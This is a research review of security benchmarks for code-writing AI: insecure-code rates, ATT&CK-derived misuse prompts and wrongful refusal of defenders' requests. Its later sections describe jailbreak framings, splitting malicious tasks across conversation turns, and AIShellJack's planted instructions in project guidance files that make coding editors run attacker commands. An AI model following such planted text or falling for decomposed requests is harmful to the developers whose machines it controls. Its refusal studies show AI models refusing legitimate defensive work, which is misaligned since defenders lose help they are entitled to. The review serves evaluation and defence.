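Meta's CyberSecEval starts from code that people have published. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wrote 189 detection rules for 50 CWE entries in eight programming languages and ran them over a large collection of open-source code. Each match became a test in one of two ways. An autocomplete test gives the model the ten lines before the insecure one and lets it continue. For an instruct test, a language model turns the insecure line and the code around it into a request for similar code. The same rules then check the answer. (The suite also has tests of help with attacks, which start from ATT&CK.)

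Across seven models, the answers were insecure 30% of the time on average, and the models that were better at coding tended to do worse. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that better models also learn more of the insecure habits in their training data. Mining real code makes the tests realistic, since each comes from a situation that a programmer faced. But apart from the detector's mistakes, the test set includes only cases where a human wrote insecure code, so the models' 30% can't show whether they write safer code than people do.

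### PurpCode: from a rule to broken code to a request

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) needed many more prompts to train a safer coding model than anyone could write by hand. Their method in *PurpCode* starts with a security rule, moves to code that breaks it, and then derives a request from that code.

The rules come from MITRE's CWE pages and the documentation of commercial code analysers, which includes rules more specific than any CWE entry, such as how to encrypt files in Amazon's cloud storage. To get code that breaks these rules, Liu and colleagues first collected flawed Python from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, and from earlier research datasets. From OSV, they took the code as it stood before the fix. Many of the research datasets were in other languages, so they had a model translate those into Python. Few of the collected programs broke the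 rarer rules, so for each of those rules they gave its documentation to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to write code that violated the rule.

Next, they ran all the code through CodeGuru, Amazon's analyser, and kept only what it confirmed as flawed.

| Source of the code | Snippets collected | Confirmed by the analyser | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV database | 8,005 | 1,934 | 24.2% |
| Earlier datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4.4% |
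| Written by a model to break a rule | 19,284 | 2,485 | 12.9% |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 7.9% |

The OSV row is the most surprising, because that code comes from real vulnerabilities that had been reported and fixed, yet the analyser confirmed less than a quarter of it as vulnerable. Some of those flaws may depend on code outside the snippet, and CodeGuru has only 131 documented Python detectors. The confirmed code spans 90 CWE entries, 3.3 times as many as the next-best dataset but less than a tenth of the 943 in the catalogue. The check makes the seeds more trustworthy, but it also limits the test set to weaknesses that one analyser can recognise.

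In the last step, DeepSeek-R1 receives a piece of confirmed code, the rule it breaks and a strategy, and writes prompts likely to bring the flaw back. It does this over several rounds, each time with an instruction to produce something different from before. The result was about 69,000 prompts of three kinds:

- About 26,000 are instructions. An implicit instruction describes only what the code should do, while an explicit one adds details that force the flaw.
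- About 21,000 supply the harmless beginning of a program whose natural continuation could be vulnerable.
- About 21,000 supply code that is already vulnerable and ask for changes to it.

For the user lookup, the rule would forbid building database commands from outside text, and the seed would be a function that pastes the user's name into a command. The implicit instruction would be nearly the same request as before. The explicit instruction would also tell the model to paste the name into the command. The harmless beginning might be a program that connects to the database, reads the name, and then stops.

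These prompts test different things. The implicit instructions and the unfinished programs test what the model does when the prompt leaves the implementation open. An explicit instruction tests whether the model will resist a bad specification, which also seems a reasonable thing to want. The editing prompts are the hardest to interpret, because the flaw may already have been in the user's code. Liu and colleagues point out that some of them only get the model to repeat vulnerable code, which adds no harm but still triggers the analyser. Anyone reusing the collection to measure a failure rate would do well to report results for each kind of prompt separately.

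On CyberSecEval's instruct tests, 80.8% of the trained model's answers were secure by CodeGuru's standards, compared with 64.5% to 72.3% for five other models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In a smaller version of the experiment, training raised the share of secure code from 39.6% to 98.4% on a benchmark that CodeQL grades, but only from 48% to 52% on the Python part of CWEval, where the code also has to work. That difference suggests the model may have learned to avoid what analysers flag more than it learned to write secure, working programs.

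*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of PurpCode's last steps. A model reads MITRE's examples for a CWE entry and writes harmless coding tasks that use the same software library. A filter removes any mention of attacks and any words from the entry's title that would give away the weakness. The target model then answers each request, and the request stays in the set only if an analyser finds a flaw in the answer. This confirms that the request leads the target to write flawed code, which a check of the seed code can't do, but it also selects for requests that the target fails.

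### Rates measured in 2026

Santos de Moura and colleagues conducted the broadest recent measurement, collecting 100 answers to each CWEval task from each of 32 models, or 380,800 programs in total. The tasks cover 31 CWE entries in five languages, and the prompts do not mention security. The main measure is the share of all answers that work but fail the security test. Among the newest models from the seven developers in the study, released between February and August 2026, this share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers worked, so roughly 30% of its working programs were insecure.

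In every family, the newest models produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest ones, contrary to the pattern Bhatt and colleagues saw in 2023. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working but insecure answers was 17.5 percentage points below GPT-4o's. Google's share hardly changed, because its models became more capable about as fast as they became more secure. The averages also don't show that almost every model still has certain weaknesses. One is log injection, in which a program writes outside text to a log without removing line breaks, so that someone can forge entries. Other weaknesses have come back. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones on requests to search a text, because their code treated the search term as a pattern, and a badly chosen pattern can keep the computer busy for a long time.

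The programming language also affects the results, even for a single CWE entry. When the task was to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm, which avoids the flaw, so the result depends partly on the library.

Other 2026 studies report very different figures. *Broken by Default* (2026) covers 500 prompts and seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports a particularly high flaw rate for integer arithmetic, at 87%. Einstein and colleagues found flaws in 23% of answers even though they told the models to write secure code and named the weaknesses they would check for.

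| Study | Requests | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | 119 short functions, no mention of security | Code works but fails a security test | 13% to 28% |
| Einstein and colleagues | 250 Python tasks from a process that selects for flaws, with instructions to write securely | Analyser alert | 23% |
| *Broken by Default* | 500 prompts | Vulnerability found by the study's own checks | 48% to 62% |
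| Manolov and colleagues | 150 cryptography tasks, neutral wording | A judge finds at least one flaw | 74% |
| Chenail-Larcher and colleagues | 101 Python tasks chosen to bring out flaws, two small models | Analyser alert | 90% to 95% |

Averaging these rates would make no sense because the models, tasks and definitions of failure all differ. The highest rates also come from a specialised field and from a set of prompts selected to produce failures.

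Models also tend to write less secure code for larger tasks than for short functions. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the correct server programs in the BaxBench benchmark. On SusVibes, which gives coding agents tasks from real repositories, most of the working solutions were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. This fits the low scores Wu and colleagues found for coding agents.

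### Whether derived prompts steer the model

All these prompts come from known flaws, so they may push the model towards those flaws and make its code look worse than it usually is. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) raises a version of this objection, that scenarios written for a study may not represent what programmers actually ask. The prompts could steer a model through their wording, the code they supply, or the way testers select them, and the evidence for each is different.

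Manolov and colleagues tested the effect of wording by writing each cryptography task in three versions that differed only in their security guidance. The neutral version gave none, the secure version described good practice, and the insecure version included bad advice of the kind developers really give, such as switching off a check for compatibility. Across seven models, 76.9% of programs were vulnerable with the insecure wording, 74.2% with the neutral and 71.7% with the secure. Since openly bad advice added less than three percentage points to the neutral figure, the wording of a neutral prompt based on a known flaw is unlikely to explain much of its failure rate. But the measure counts a program as vulnerable if it has any flaw. About three quarters of programs had one even with the neutral wording, so bad advice could add a new flaw to many of them without changing the figure.

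A description taken from flawed code can also include the flaw. One request in *LLMSecEval* is for a web page that redirects visitors to another address if that address matches a pattern. The source program was vulnerable because it accepted any address containing the approved site's name. The request specifies a pattern that does the same, so a model that follows it will write vulnerable code. Tony and colleagues removed explicit mentions of vulnerabilities, but this doesn't remove a flaw that is part of the specification. At least 85 of the 150 requests come from programs that Pearce and colleagues had marked as vulnerable, so other requests may have the same problem.

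The code surrounding the part the model must complete has a much larger effect than the wording of the request. In extra experiments, Pearce and colleagues varied one SQL injection scenario in 16 ways. The original gave 6 vulnerable completions out of 25. Rewording the comment raised that to 10, and so did asking for the code "in a secure manner", though that second result is odd and may be mostly noise. When they added another database function to the file, 17 of 18 completions were vulnerable if that function was unsafe, and none of 18 were if it was safe.

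A test set whose prompts include flawed code, as PurpCode's editing prompts do, probably overstates how often the model would introduce a flaw in a clean file. But developers also work in files that already contain flaws, and a test that used only clean code would understate the problem for them.

The objection is strongest when applied to selection. If a tester drafts a hundred requests and keeps the twenty that produced a flaw, the failure rate on those twenty must overstate the rate for the hundred. *RiskyPy* gives some idea of how much this matters. Its pipeline drops a task if a small model can't write working code for it, or if two analysers find nothing wrong with the code that a second model writes. One of the analysers raised no alerts on 5% to 10% of two other small models' answers to the 101 remaining tasks, compared with 27% to 30% of their answers to 176 tasks dropped as too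 difficult.

The dropped tasks are an imperfect comparison because they were dropped for their difficulty, but the analyser still flagged about 70% of the answers to them. Only 4 of the 101 remaining tasks had needed rewording to bring out a flaw. Most of the high rate seems to have come from the earlier decision to ask about risky areas, such as running system commands and reading files, and from an analyser that reports anything from warnings to exploitable flaws.

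### A stress test and a prevalence estimate

The objection would be decisive if these test sets were meant to estimate how much everyday AI-written code is vulnerable. Most are stress tests, which look for conditions under which a model fails. The two are related by simple arithmetic. If $p_k$ is the share of everyday requests that are of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the model's failure rate on that kind, then

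$$\text{everyday rate} = \sum_k p_k \, r_k$$

A stress test measures $r_k$ for a few kinds of request, chosen because testers expect the rate to be high, and provides no information about $p_k$. Suppose 10% of a team's requests involve putting outside text into a database command, a file path or a web page, and the model gets 40% of those wrong. On everything else, it gets 1% wrong. The everyday rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. A test set built from the risky requests would give 40%, which is correct for those requests but not for the team's requests as a whole.

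Someone deciding what to fix needs the 40% and the name of the weakness. Someone comparing two versions of a model also needs the rate for each weakness, because the average can hide a large change in one $r_k$. The everyday rate is better for estimating how much reviewing a team will have to do. A rate of 4.9% is still not very reassuring, because an intruder may need only one vulnerable function, and a project with 200 generated functions would have about ten.

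Estimates from real use also disagree. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study that found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets generated by Copilot in public GitHub projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files whose authors credited an AI tool. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that security issues made up 4.7% of all issues found in AI-written code, but this figure doesn't show what share of programs had one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined code from 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that it was often insecure, as earlier studies using invented requests had found. They also found that users rarely asked about security.

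These figures are also biased. A person has usually handled the code in a public repository and may have corrected it, and researchers can only count AI-written code they can identify. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) adds that neither kind of study normally compares the AI's code with a human-written version of the same function.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found fewer analyser alerts in AI-written code than in human code, at 10.04 per thousand lines against 13.56. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. A model that often fails a stress test may therefore still write code that is about as safe as human code in ordinary use.

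Some evidence suggests that the failures found by stress tests also matter in ordinary use. Einstein and colleagues used their generated prompts to tune a system prompt that warns a model about its typical mistakes. They then tested it on 203 tasks adapted from developers' real sessions with coding agents, none of which were used in the tuning. The share of answers that passed their tests without an analyser alert rose by up to 13.5%. The system prompt would probably have helped little on these tasks if the generated prompts had exposed only flaws that real requests never trigger.

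## Turning catalogued attacker techniques into test cases

Testers can turn an ATT&CK technique, such as listing the files on a computer, into two tests. In one, the tester asks a model for a program that lists the files and checks whether the model provides it. In the other, a developer asks a coding agent for something unrelated, but the project contains planted text meant to make the agent list the files itself. The first test needs only a chat model, while the second needs an agent with tools and a log of the commands it ran.

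### Requests for help in CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval, by Bhatt and colleagues, includes an early large-scale test of the first kind, covering ten ATT&CK categories. Security professionals wrote three lists of sentence fragments: openings, such as a claim to be a security analyst; phrases for the kind of help wanted; and short descriptions of attack techniques. Bhatt and colleagues joined every opening to every phrase and every technique, then had a Llama model rewrite the results to make them more varied and complex. They ended up with 100 prompts per category, or 1,000 in all.

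Each target answered every prompt three times. A pattern matcher picked out the refusals. For each remaining answer, one model explained what it would mean for an attack, and another judged whether it would help an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand. When the procedure marked an answer as helpful to an attacker, it was right 94% of the time (its precision), and it caught 84% of the answers that were helpful (its recall).

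On average, the seven models helped with 52% of the requests. The true figure was probably a little higher, because the procedure missed helpful answers more often than it labelled unhelpful ones as helpful. If the hand-checked sample was representative, the corrected rate is 0.52 × 0.94 / 0.84, or about 58%. Models specialised in code helped more often than general ones, perhaps because they were more capable or had received less safety training. The models helped most often with discovery and reconnaissance, which involve finding and studying potential victims. They helped least often with evasion (staying hidden on a compromised machine) and execution (getting the intruder's code to run).

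These results are now mainly of historical interest. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests in March and April 2024 for *CyberSecEval 2*. Average compliance had fallen to 28%, and the gap between the most and least refused groups of categories had shrunk from 34 percentage points to 10. They took this as a sign that developers were paying more attention to the problem. But the set of models had also changed, with Llama 3 and Google's Gemini among the additions, so the drop in compliance doesn't show how much any one model improved.

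### Tasks spread over several turns

Someone who expects a refusal can split the request into parts and ask for each one separately. Suppose a maths tutoring bot has instructions not to reveal the answer to 7 × 8. A pupil could get the answer without requesting it directly by asking for 7 × 4 and then asking the bot to double the result.

Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, built a test set around this idea. Its 13 categories are kinds of malicious program, such as ransomware and keyloggers, rather than ATT&CK techniques. Zhou and colleagues prepared 387 seed phrases across these categories, each with a definition and real examples, and a language model turned them into 1,821 requests. The model also produced two larger sets:

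- For 5,430 jailbreak prompts, it received five strategies at a time, drawn at random from a list of 17, and used them to disguise a request.
- For 3,601 conversations, it split a malicious task into as many as five smaller requests. Each turn has a label for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point, on a four-level scale from benign to malicious.

Average rejection rates were 13.0% to 54.5% for closed models and 2.5% to 49.0% for open ones. Splitting the task across a conversation, rather than using a single prompt, lowered the rejection rate by 45.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. All the models are at least a generation old, so the drop may be larger or smaller for newer ones.

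A low rejection rate is harder to interpret for a conversation than for a single request. Zhou and colleagues want a model to step in once the malicious purpose becomes evident, so it should answer the harmless early turns. A single rate per model doesn't show whether the model stopped at the right moment or refused the first innocent question. A tester could get a finer score by using the labels on the turns to record how suspicious the conversation was when the model stopped helping. *FragBench* (2026) makes the task harder by spreading the pieces of an attack over separate sessions. Its attacks cover 22 ATT&CK techniques.

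Zhou and colleagues also trained nine open models on MoCHA's prompts. They left logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a certain condition) out of the training data to see whether the models would refuse a category they hadn't been trained on. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rejection rate for logic bombs rose from 38% to 71%, so it had learned to refuse more than the categories in its training data. Its scores on standard programming exercises barely changed. But these exercises don't resemble attacks, so a model that refused any question mentioning malware could score just as well. Detecting refusals of harmless questions requires harmless prompts that look like harmful ones.

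### Dual-use requests and wrongful refusals

An administrator and an intruder may ask a model for the same network-scanning program in the same words, the administrator to find services that should not be open and the intruder to find a way in. If the model refuses this request a share $r$ of the time, it wrongly refuses $r$ of the administrators and wrongly helps $1 - r$ of the intruders. These two error rates add up to 1 for every model, so the prompt can show how cautious a model is but not how well it distinguishes administrators from intruders.

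Many catalogued techniques lead to prompts like this. CyberSecEval was supposed to test openly malicious requests, but in the 2023 paper's sample openings, the user claims to be a researcher, security analyst or security tester. Bhatt and colleagues also report conflicting findings on ambiguous requests. Models were better at withholding help when a request could plausibly be innocent, but they helped most in the categories that seemed most ambiguous. Some of the 52% may have been appropriate answers to reasonable questions.

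The 2024 version added a measure of the opposite error, the false refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. To measure it, Bhatt and colleagues wrote cybersecurity prompts that may look malicious but are not. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. On the attack requests alone, CodeLlama-70B had looked like a great improvement on earlier code models, with a refusal rate close to those of the best models tested. Some other test sets also include harmless counterparts. JailbreakBench, one of the collections that Young and Moody reviewed, pairs each of its 100 kinds of misuse with a benign analogue.

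Invented borderline prompts may differ from what defenders ask in practice. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Since all the prompts served a legitimate defence, every refusal was a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts on average, if vague or deflecting answers count as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. By task, it ranged from zero for reading logs to 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a machine).

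Prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts without it. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but the prompts in them cover different tasks, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole gap.

More surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the user mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, but only 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the refused prompts, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because retrying only the refused prompts can lower the rate but can't raise it. The highest rate they report, 50%, is for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. Their other percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both, so this figure is very uncertain.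 Still, the results suggest that a claimed job or permission can affect refusals in either direction. A test set that includes such claims should also include the same requests without them.

Because reasonable people also disagree about where a model should stop helping, *CyberDualEval* (2026) records refusals separately for each phase of a task instead of setting a single correct threshold. It tests whether refusals become more common as the output gets closer to a usable weapon. Under all its policy settings, a model should help with analysis and refuse to write the exploit, but the settings differ on what comes between. It also counts refusals by the provider's filter, such as when the service switches from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 after the filter detects a cyber request.

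Other researchers have tried to define what a model should refuse. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) set out refusal criteria for offensive-security tasks and a way to test agents both with and without adversarial pressure. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes basing the decision on the content of a request, which seems sensible because users can easily disguise their intent. None of these approaches can distinguish an honest administrator from a dishonest one who sends the same words, but they do make the policy behind a refusal score explicit.

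### Planted instructions in AIShellJack

The dual-use problem mostly disappears when an attack is delivered through planted text. Listing files may be harmless, but a developer who asked for something else didn't authorise it. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses planted text to test coding editors. Its framework, AIShellJack, has 314 test cases covering 70 techniques in 11 ATT&CK categories.

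The actions come from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that organisations run to check whether their security software detects a given technique. Each test has an ATT&CK technique, a description and a command. Liu and colleagues selected tests for Linux and removed openly hostile language from the descriptions, because a real attacker would also hide the purpose. They put each description into the same wrapper text and added it to a file of coding guidance like those developers download and import into their projects. An agent is supposed to follow much of what such a file contains, so a planted instruction is probably harder to recognise there than in an email.

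In the threat model, the attacker controls the imported file but has no access to the developer's machine, and the developer has switched on automatic approval of commands. In every main test, the developer asked for the code to be reorganised according to the project's guidance, and the framework recorded the commands that the editor ran.

Liu and colleagues ran all 314 cases in Cursor on each of five open-source projects, letting the editor choose the model. The projects were written in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python and C++ and ranged from 1,400 to 10,000 lines. They then ran the cases on one TypeScript project in four other combinations of editor and model, bringing the total to 2,826 runs.

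A run counted as a success if the editor's commands sufficiently matched the expected one, even if the action was incomplete. Two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found the automatic decision correct in 99.1%. Of the successful attacks, 89.6% completed the action. If that share applies throughout, counting only completed actions would lower the highest success rate from 84.1% to about 75%.

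Across the five projects, Cursor's success rate for attacks ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% when it chose the model. The often-quoted range of 41% to 84% also includes the other combinations, which all used the TypeScript project:

| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the editor | 83.4% | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) | 41.1% |

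The editor mattered at least as much as the model. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so neither model was safer in both editors. The ideal response was to continue with the user's task, and Copilot with Gemini came close to this in 44.9% of cases by running only ordinary development commands.

Assuming automatic approval makes the results less relevant to cautious developers, but it doesn't fully explain them. In another experiment, the planted text contained an instruction to add the unwanted action to the project's code, where it could run the next time the developer ran the program. The editor added it in 277 of 314 cases. Liu and colleagues also list several vulnerabilities disclosed since then that let an attack start before the developer sees any warning.

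### Success by ATT&CK category

The next table gives AIShellJack's results for Cursor by category, averaged over the five projects. The last two columns come from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026), which tested two agents with malicious skill files. A skill file contains instructions for a particular kind of task.

| ATT&CK category | AIShellJack test cases | Cursor, 2025 (%) | Gemini agent, 2026 (%) | Qwen agent, 2026 (%) |
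|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 87.2 |
| Discovery | 56 | 91.1 | 97.1 | 75.9 |
| Impact | 20 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 56.2 |
| Command and control | 17 | 80.0 | 97.4 | 49.1 |
| Collection | 20 | 77.0 | 97.9 | 60.4 |
| Execution | 30 | 75.3 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Privilege escalation | 38 | 71.5 | 95.5 | 77.7 |
| Credential access | 39 | 68.2 | 97.1 | 70.1 |
| Defence evasion | 113 | 67.6 | 96.1 | 84.7 |
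| Persistence | 37 | 62.7 | 93.8 | 60.4 |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 55.6 | 95.5 | 38.5 |

The category counts in the table add up to 382 because some test cases belong to more than one category. The highest rate, for initial access, comes from only three cases, each run once on each of the five projects. Exfiltration, which means getting data out, has the lowest rate for both Cursor and the Qwen agent, but the Gemini agent did it 95.5% of the time. The Gemini agent's rates are high in every category, so the ranking may depend more on the particular agent than on the ATT&CK category.

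Exfiltration can also require several steps, each of which can fail. *CARI* (2026), another study of planted instructions in coding agents, records intermediate steps separately and counts a multi-stage attack as successful only if the final step works. It also repeats each attack 15 times, whereas AIShellJack runs each test once.

Liu and colleagues used 20 of the collection cases to test the effect of wording. Varying the developer's request made little difference, with between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeding. The wrapper mattered much more, as the original succeeded 15 times but two reduced versions succeeded only once or not at all.

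The 314 cases in AIShellJack plant instructions for different actions, but they share almost everything else, including the wrapper around those instructions. If a vendor made its editor ignore that wrapper, the attack success rate could drop sharply in all 11 categories at once, while the editor might still be vulnerable to text built in another way. AIShellJack therefore covers many attack goals but very few ways of constructing and delivering an attack.

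### Crossing two lists

A tester can list goals and ways to frame them, then combine every goal with every framing. CyberSecEval did this with its fragments. MalwareBench, another collection in Young and Moody's review, combines 320 requests for malicious code with 11 jailbreak methods to make 3,520 prompts. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 125 harmful requests with 912 framings from a public collection to make 114,000 prompts.

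Crossing goals with framings is useful for comparisons because each goal appears with every framing. In MalwareBench, models rejected 60.9% of the plain requests on average, but only 39.9% after the jailbreak methods had transformed them. A tester needs the plain version to tell whether a framing caused a failure or the model would have complied anyway. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025), which tests command-line agents, also includes both direct requests for a malicious goal and requests that combine the goal with ATT&CK techniques.

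The number of prompts greatly overstates the number of independent tests. Suppose an assistant has instructions not to do arithmetic, and a tester combines each of ten sums with each of ten framings. If the assistant does the arithmetic whenever a sum appears in a story about a shopkeeper, the tester will record ten failures from the same weakness. Adding another ten sums would produce ten more failures without revealing a new weakness.

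Standard sampling theory gives a rough idea of the difference. Let $G$ be the number of goals and $F$ the number of framings, and treat both lists as random samples of what attackers might use. Let $\rho_g$ be the share of the variation in outcomes that depends only on the goal, and $\rho_f$ the share that depends only on the framing. The number of independent prompts that would estimate the average success rate equally precisely is

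$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\rho_g}{G} + \dfrac{\rho_f}{F} + \dfrac{1-\rho_g-\rho_f}{GF}}$$

If both shares are 0.2, an illustrative value, the 114,000 prompts made by combining 125 goals with 912 framings are equivalent to about 550 independent prompts. Adding framings could never raise that number above 625 (125/0.2), but doubling the number of goals would raise it to about 980.

With only one framing, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is much smaller. If $\rho_f$ is 0.2, it stays below 5 however many goals there are. The 314 cases in AIShellJack therefore provide substantial evidence about one wrapper but very little about planted text in general. A tester who crosses lists should report the numbers of goals and framings alongside the total, as well as the success rate for each framing, so that readers can see whether a few framings account for most of the failures.

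### Labels added afterwards

Researchers can generate prompts for each attack category or sort existing prompts into categories. CyberSecEval took the first approach and generated 100 prompts for each ATT&CK category. Hossain and colleagues took the second and had six language models vote on which of 14 types of cyberattack each existing harmful request belonged to. Only the first approach ensures that every category gets a reasonable number of prompts, because the distribution in the second depends on what the original collectors happened to find. AIShellJack shares features of both, because its actions already had ATT&CK labels but the library determined how many there were in each category.

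*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Washington, maps 279 existing prompts from hacking competitions, industry contests and published research to OWASP's list of ten risks. These techniques have worked for real people, which isn't guaranteed for prompts that a model writes from a definition. But the resulting tool covers only six of the risks.

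Many testing tools also add labels to checks they already have. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS*, a documentation page for a red-teaming tool, lists 16 ATLAS tactics, gives existing checks for 15 of them, and marks the other, access to AI models, as a coverage gap. Some of the matches are loose. Under resource development, which in ATLAS means obtaining what one needs to attack an AI system, the page lists checks for whether a model helps with cybercrime, illegal drugs and indiscriminate weapons. A chatbot could fail the drugs check without revealing anything about how attackers prepare to attack AI systems. The check for indirect prompt injection appears under initial access, attack staging and exfiltration, so a single weakness could show up as three failed tactics.

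A prompt generated from a category may not fit that category. For example, Bhatt and colleagues list a sample fragment under execution that is about gathering information on an organisation from websites, which ATT&CK classifies as reconnaissance. A model that rewrites prompts for variety can move them further from their category. Someone needs to compare a sample of the finished prompts with the category's definition, whether the prompts were generated from the category or labelled afterwards. ASTRA, one of the collections in Young and Moody's review, makes this check easier by including a written explanation of the harmful intent behind every prompt.

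## Adaptive methods that search a taxonomy for failures

Most of the test sets described so far are fixed, so every target receives the same prompts. An adaptive method chooses its next prompt based on the target's earlier responses, as a determined attacker would. A taxonomy can guide that choice by showing which kinds of prompt have worked and which the method has not tried yet.

### Why fixed prompts lose force

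Developers train new models to resist published attacks, so a fixed prompt tends to succeed less often with each generation. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested the attack text supplied with AgentDojo, one of the agent benchmarks compared earlier, on two current models. The attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% with Claude Haiku 5.5. An earlier paper reported 30.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini, in a different set-up.

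As with AIShellJack's single wrapper, a low attack success rate may only mean that the model has learned to recognise this text. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attackers who could adapt succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

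Prompts also become outdated at different rates. In *ASTRA* (2025), Xu, Shen and colleagues disguised a set of malicious requests with nine published jailbreak techniques. Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts, blocked 76% of the plain requests. It blocked a higher share of requests disguised with four of the techniques, up to 95%, probably because its training had included similar disguises, and a lower share with the other five, down to 43%. A test set built from outdated disguises could therefore make a system look safer than a test set with no disguises would.

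An adaptive method can keep rewriting a failed prompt until it works, but small variations tend to stay close to the original. A taxonomy helps by giving the search other places to start.

### A grid with one prompt per cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, borrowed a method from evolutionary computing called quality-diversity search, which looks for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. They set up a grid with ten risk categories along one side, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles along the other, such as role-play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats three steps:

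1. It picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, once for the risk category and once for the attack style. The search discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

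The assistant told not to do arithmetic is a harmless example. One axis of the grid might list types of arithmetic problem and the other might list framings. If the assistant answers an addition problem set in a story about a shopkeeper, the search might rewrite it as a multiplication problem in a quiz and test whether it works better than the prompt already in the grid cell for multiplication and quizzes.

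Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, partly because scores have a maximum. Once a prompt has the maximum score, a better prompt can't score higher.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The paper calls these figures attack success rates. Since each cell holds one prompt, they measure coverage by failure, the share of risk and style combinations for which the search found a working prompt. The search had about 20 rounds per cell, so the figures don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

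Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that improved prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that a prompt that works in one category is a useful starting point for another, which is a good reason to organise a search around a taxonomy.

Like any taxonomy, the grid leaves out whatever its designers didn't list. The search also assigns each prompt to a cell before the rewriting model writes it, so a prompt filed under role-play may contain little role-play. One of the two success checks tested whether the answer matched the assigned risk category, but neither tested whether the prompt matched the assigned style.

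### ASTRA's map of coding tasks

ASTRA, a system built by Xu and colleagues, describes coding requests along six dimensions, including the type of bug, the kind of program and the type of task (writing, completing or reorganising code). It uses eight dimensions for its other domain, requests for help with malicious activity. Xu and colleagues limited both domains to requests a developer might plausibly make because, in their experience, hardened models increasingly reject outlandish ones.

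Each dimension is a knowledge graph, a map of entries linked by relations such as "is a kind of". The nearly 1,000 CWE entries, for example, fall into four broad groups, one of which is untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation. Xu and colleagues wrote the upper levels by hand because language models produced too many categories or too few and sometimes left out important ones. They used a model for the lowest level, which has too many entries for people to list. A small model gave about 30 distinct safety problems for an email agent when asked directly, but about 260 when they had it first name some 20 aspects of the subject and then list problems under each.

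ASTRA then samples 3,000 prompts evenly across the map, and a panel of strong models, defended systems and the CodeGuru analyser assesses each one. A prompt's risk is the share of the panel that detects a violation, and each broader category inherits the results of the entries below it. The most useful prompts are boundary cases, on which the panel disagrees. In one, an unfinished web program looks up a user by name, as in the earlier SQL injection example, but a variable name suggests that the text is trustworthy. CodeGuru flags the program, while some of the models classify it as safe.

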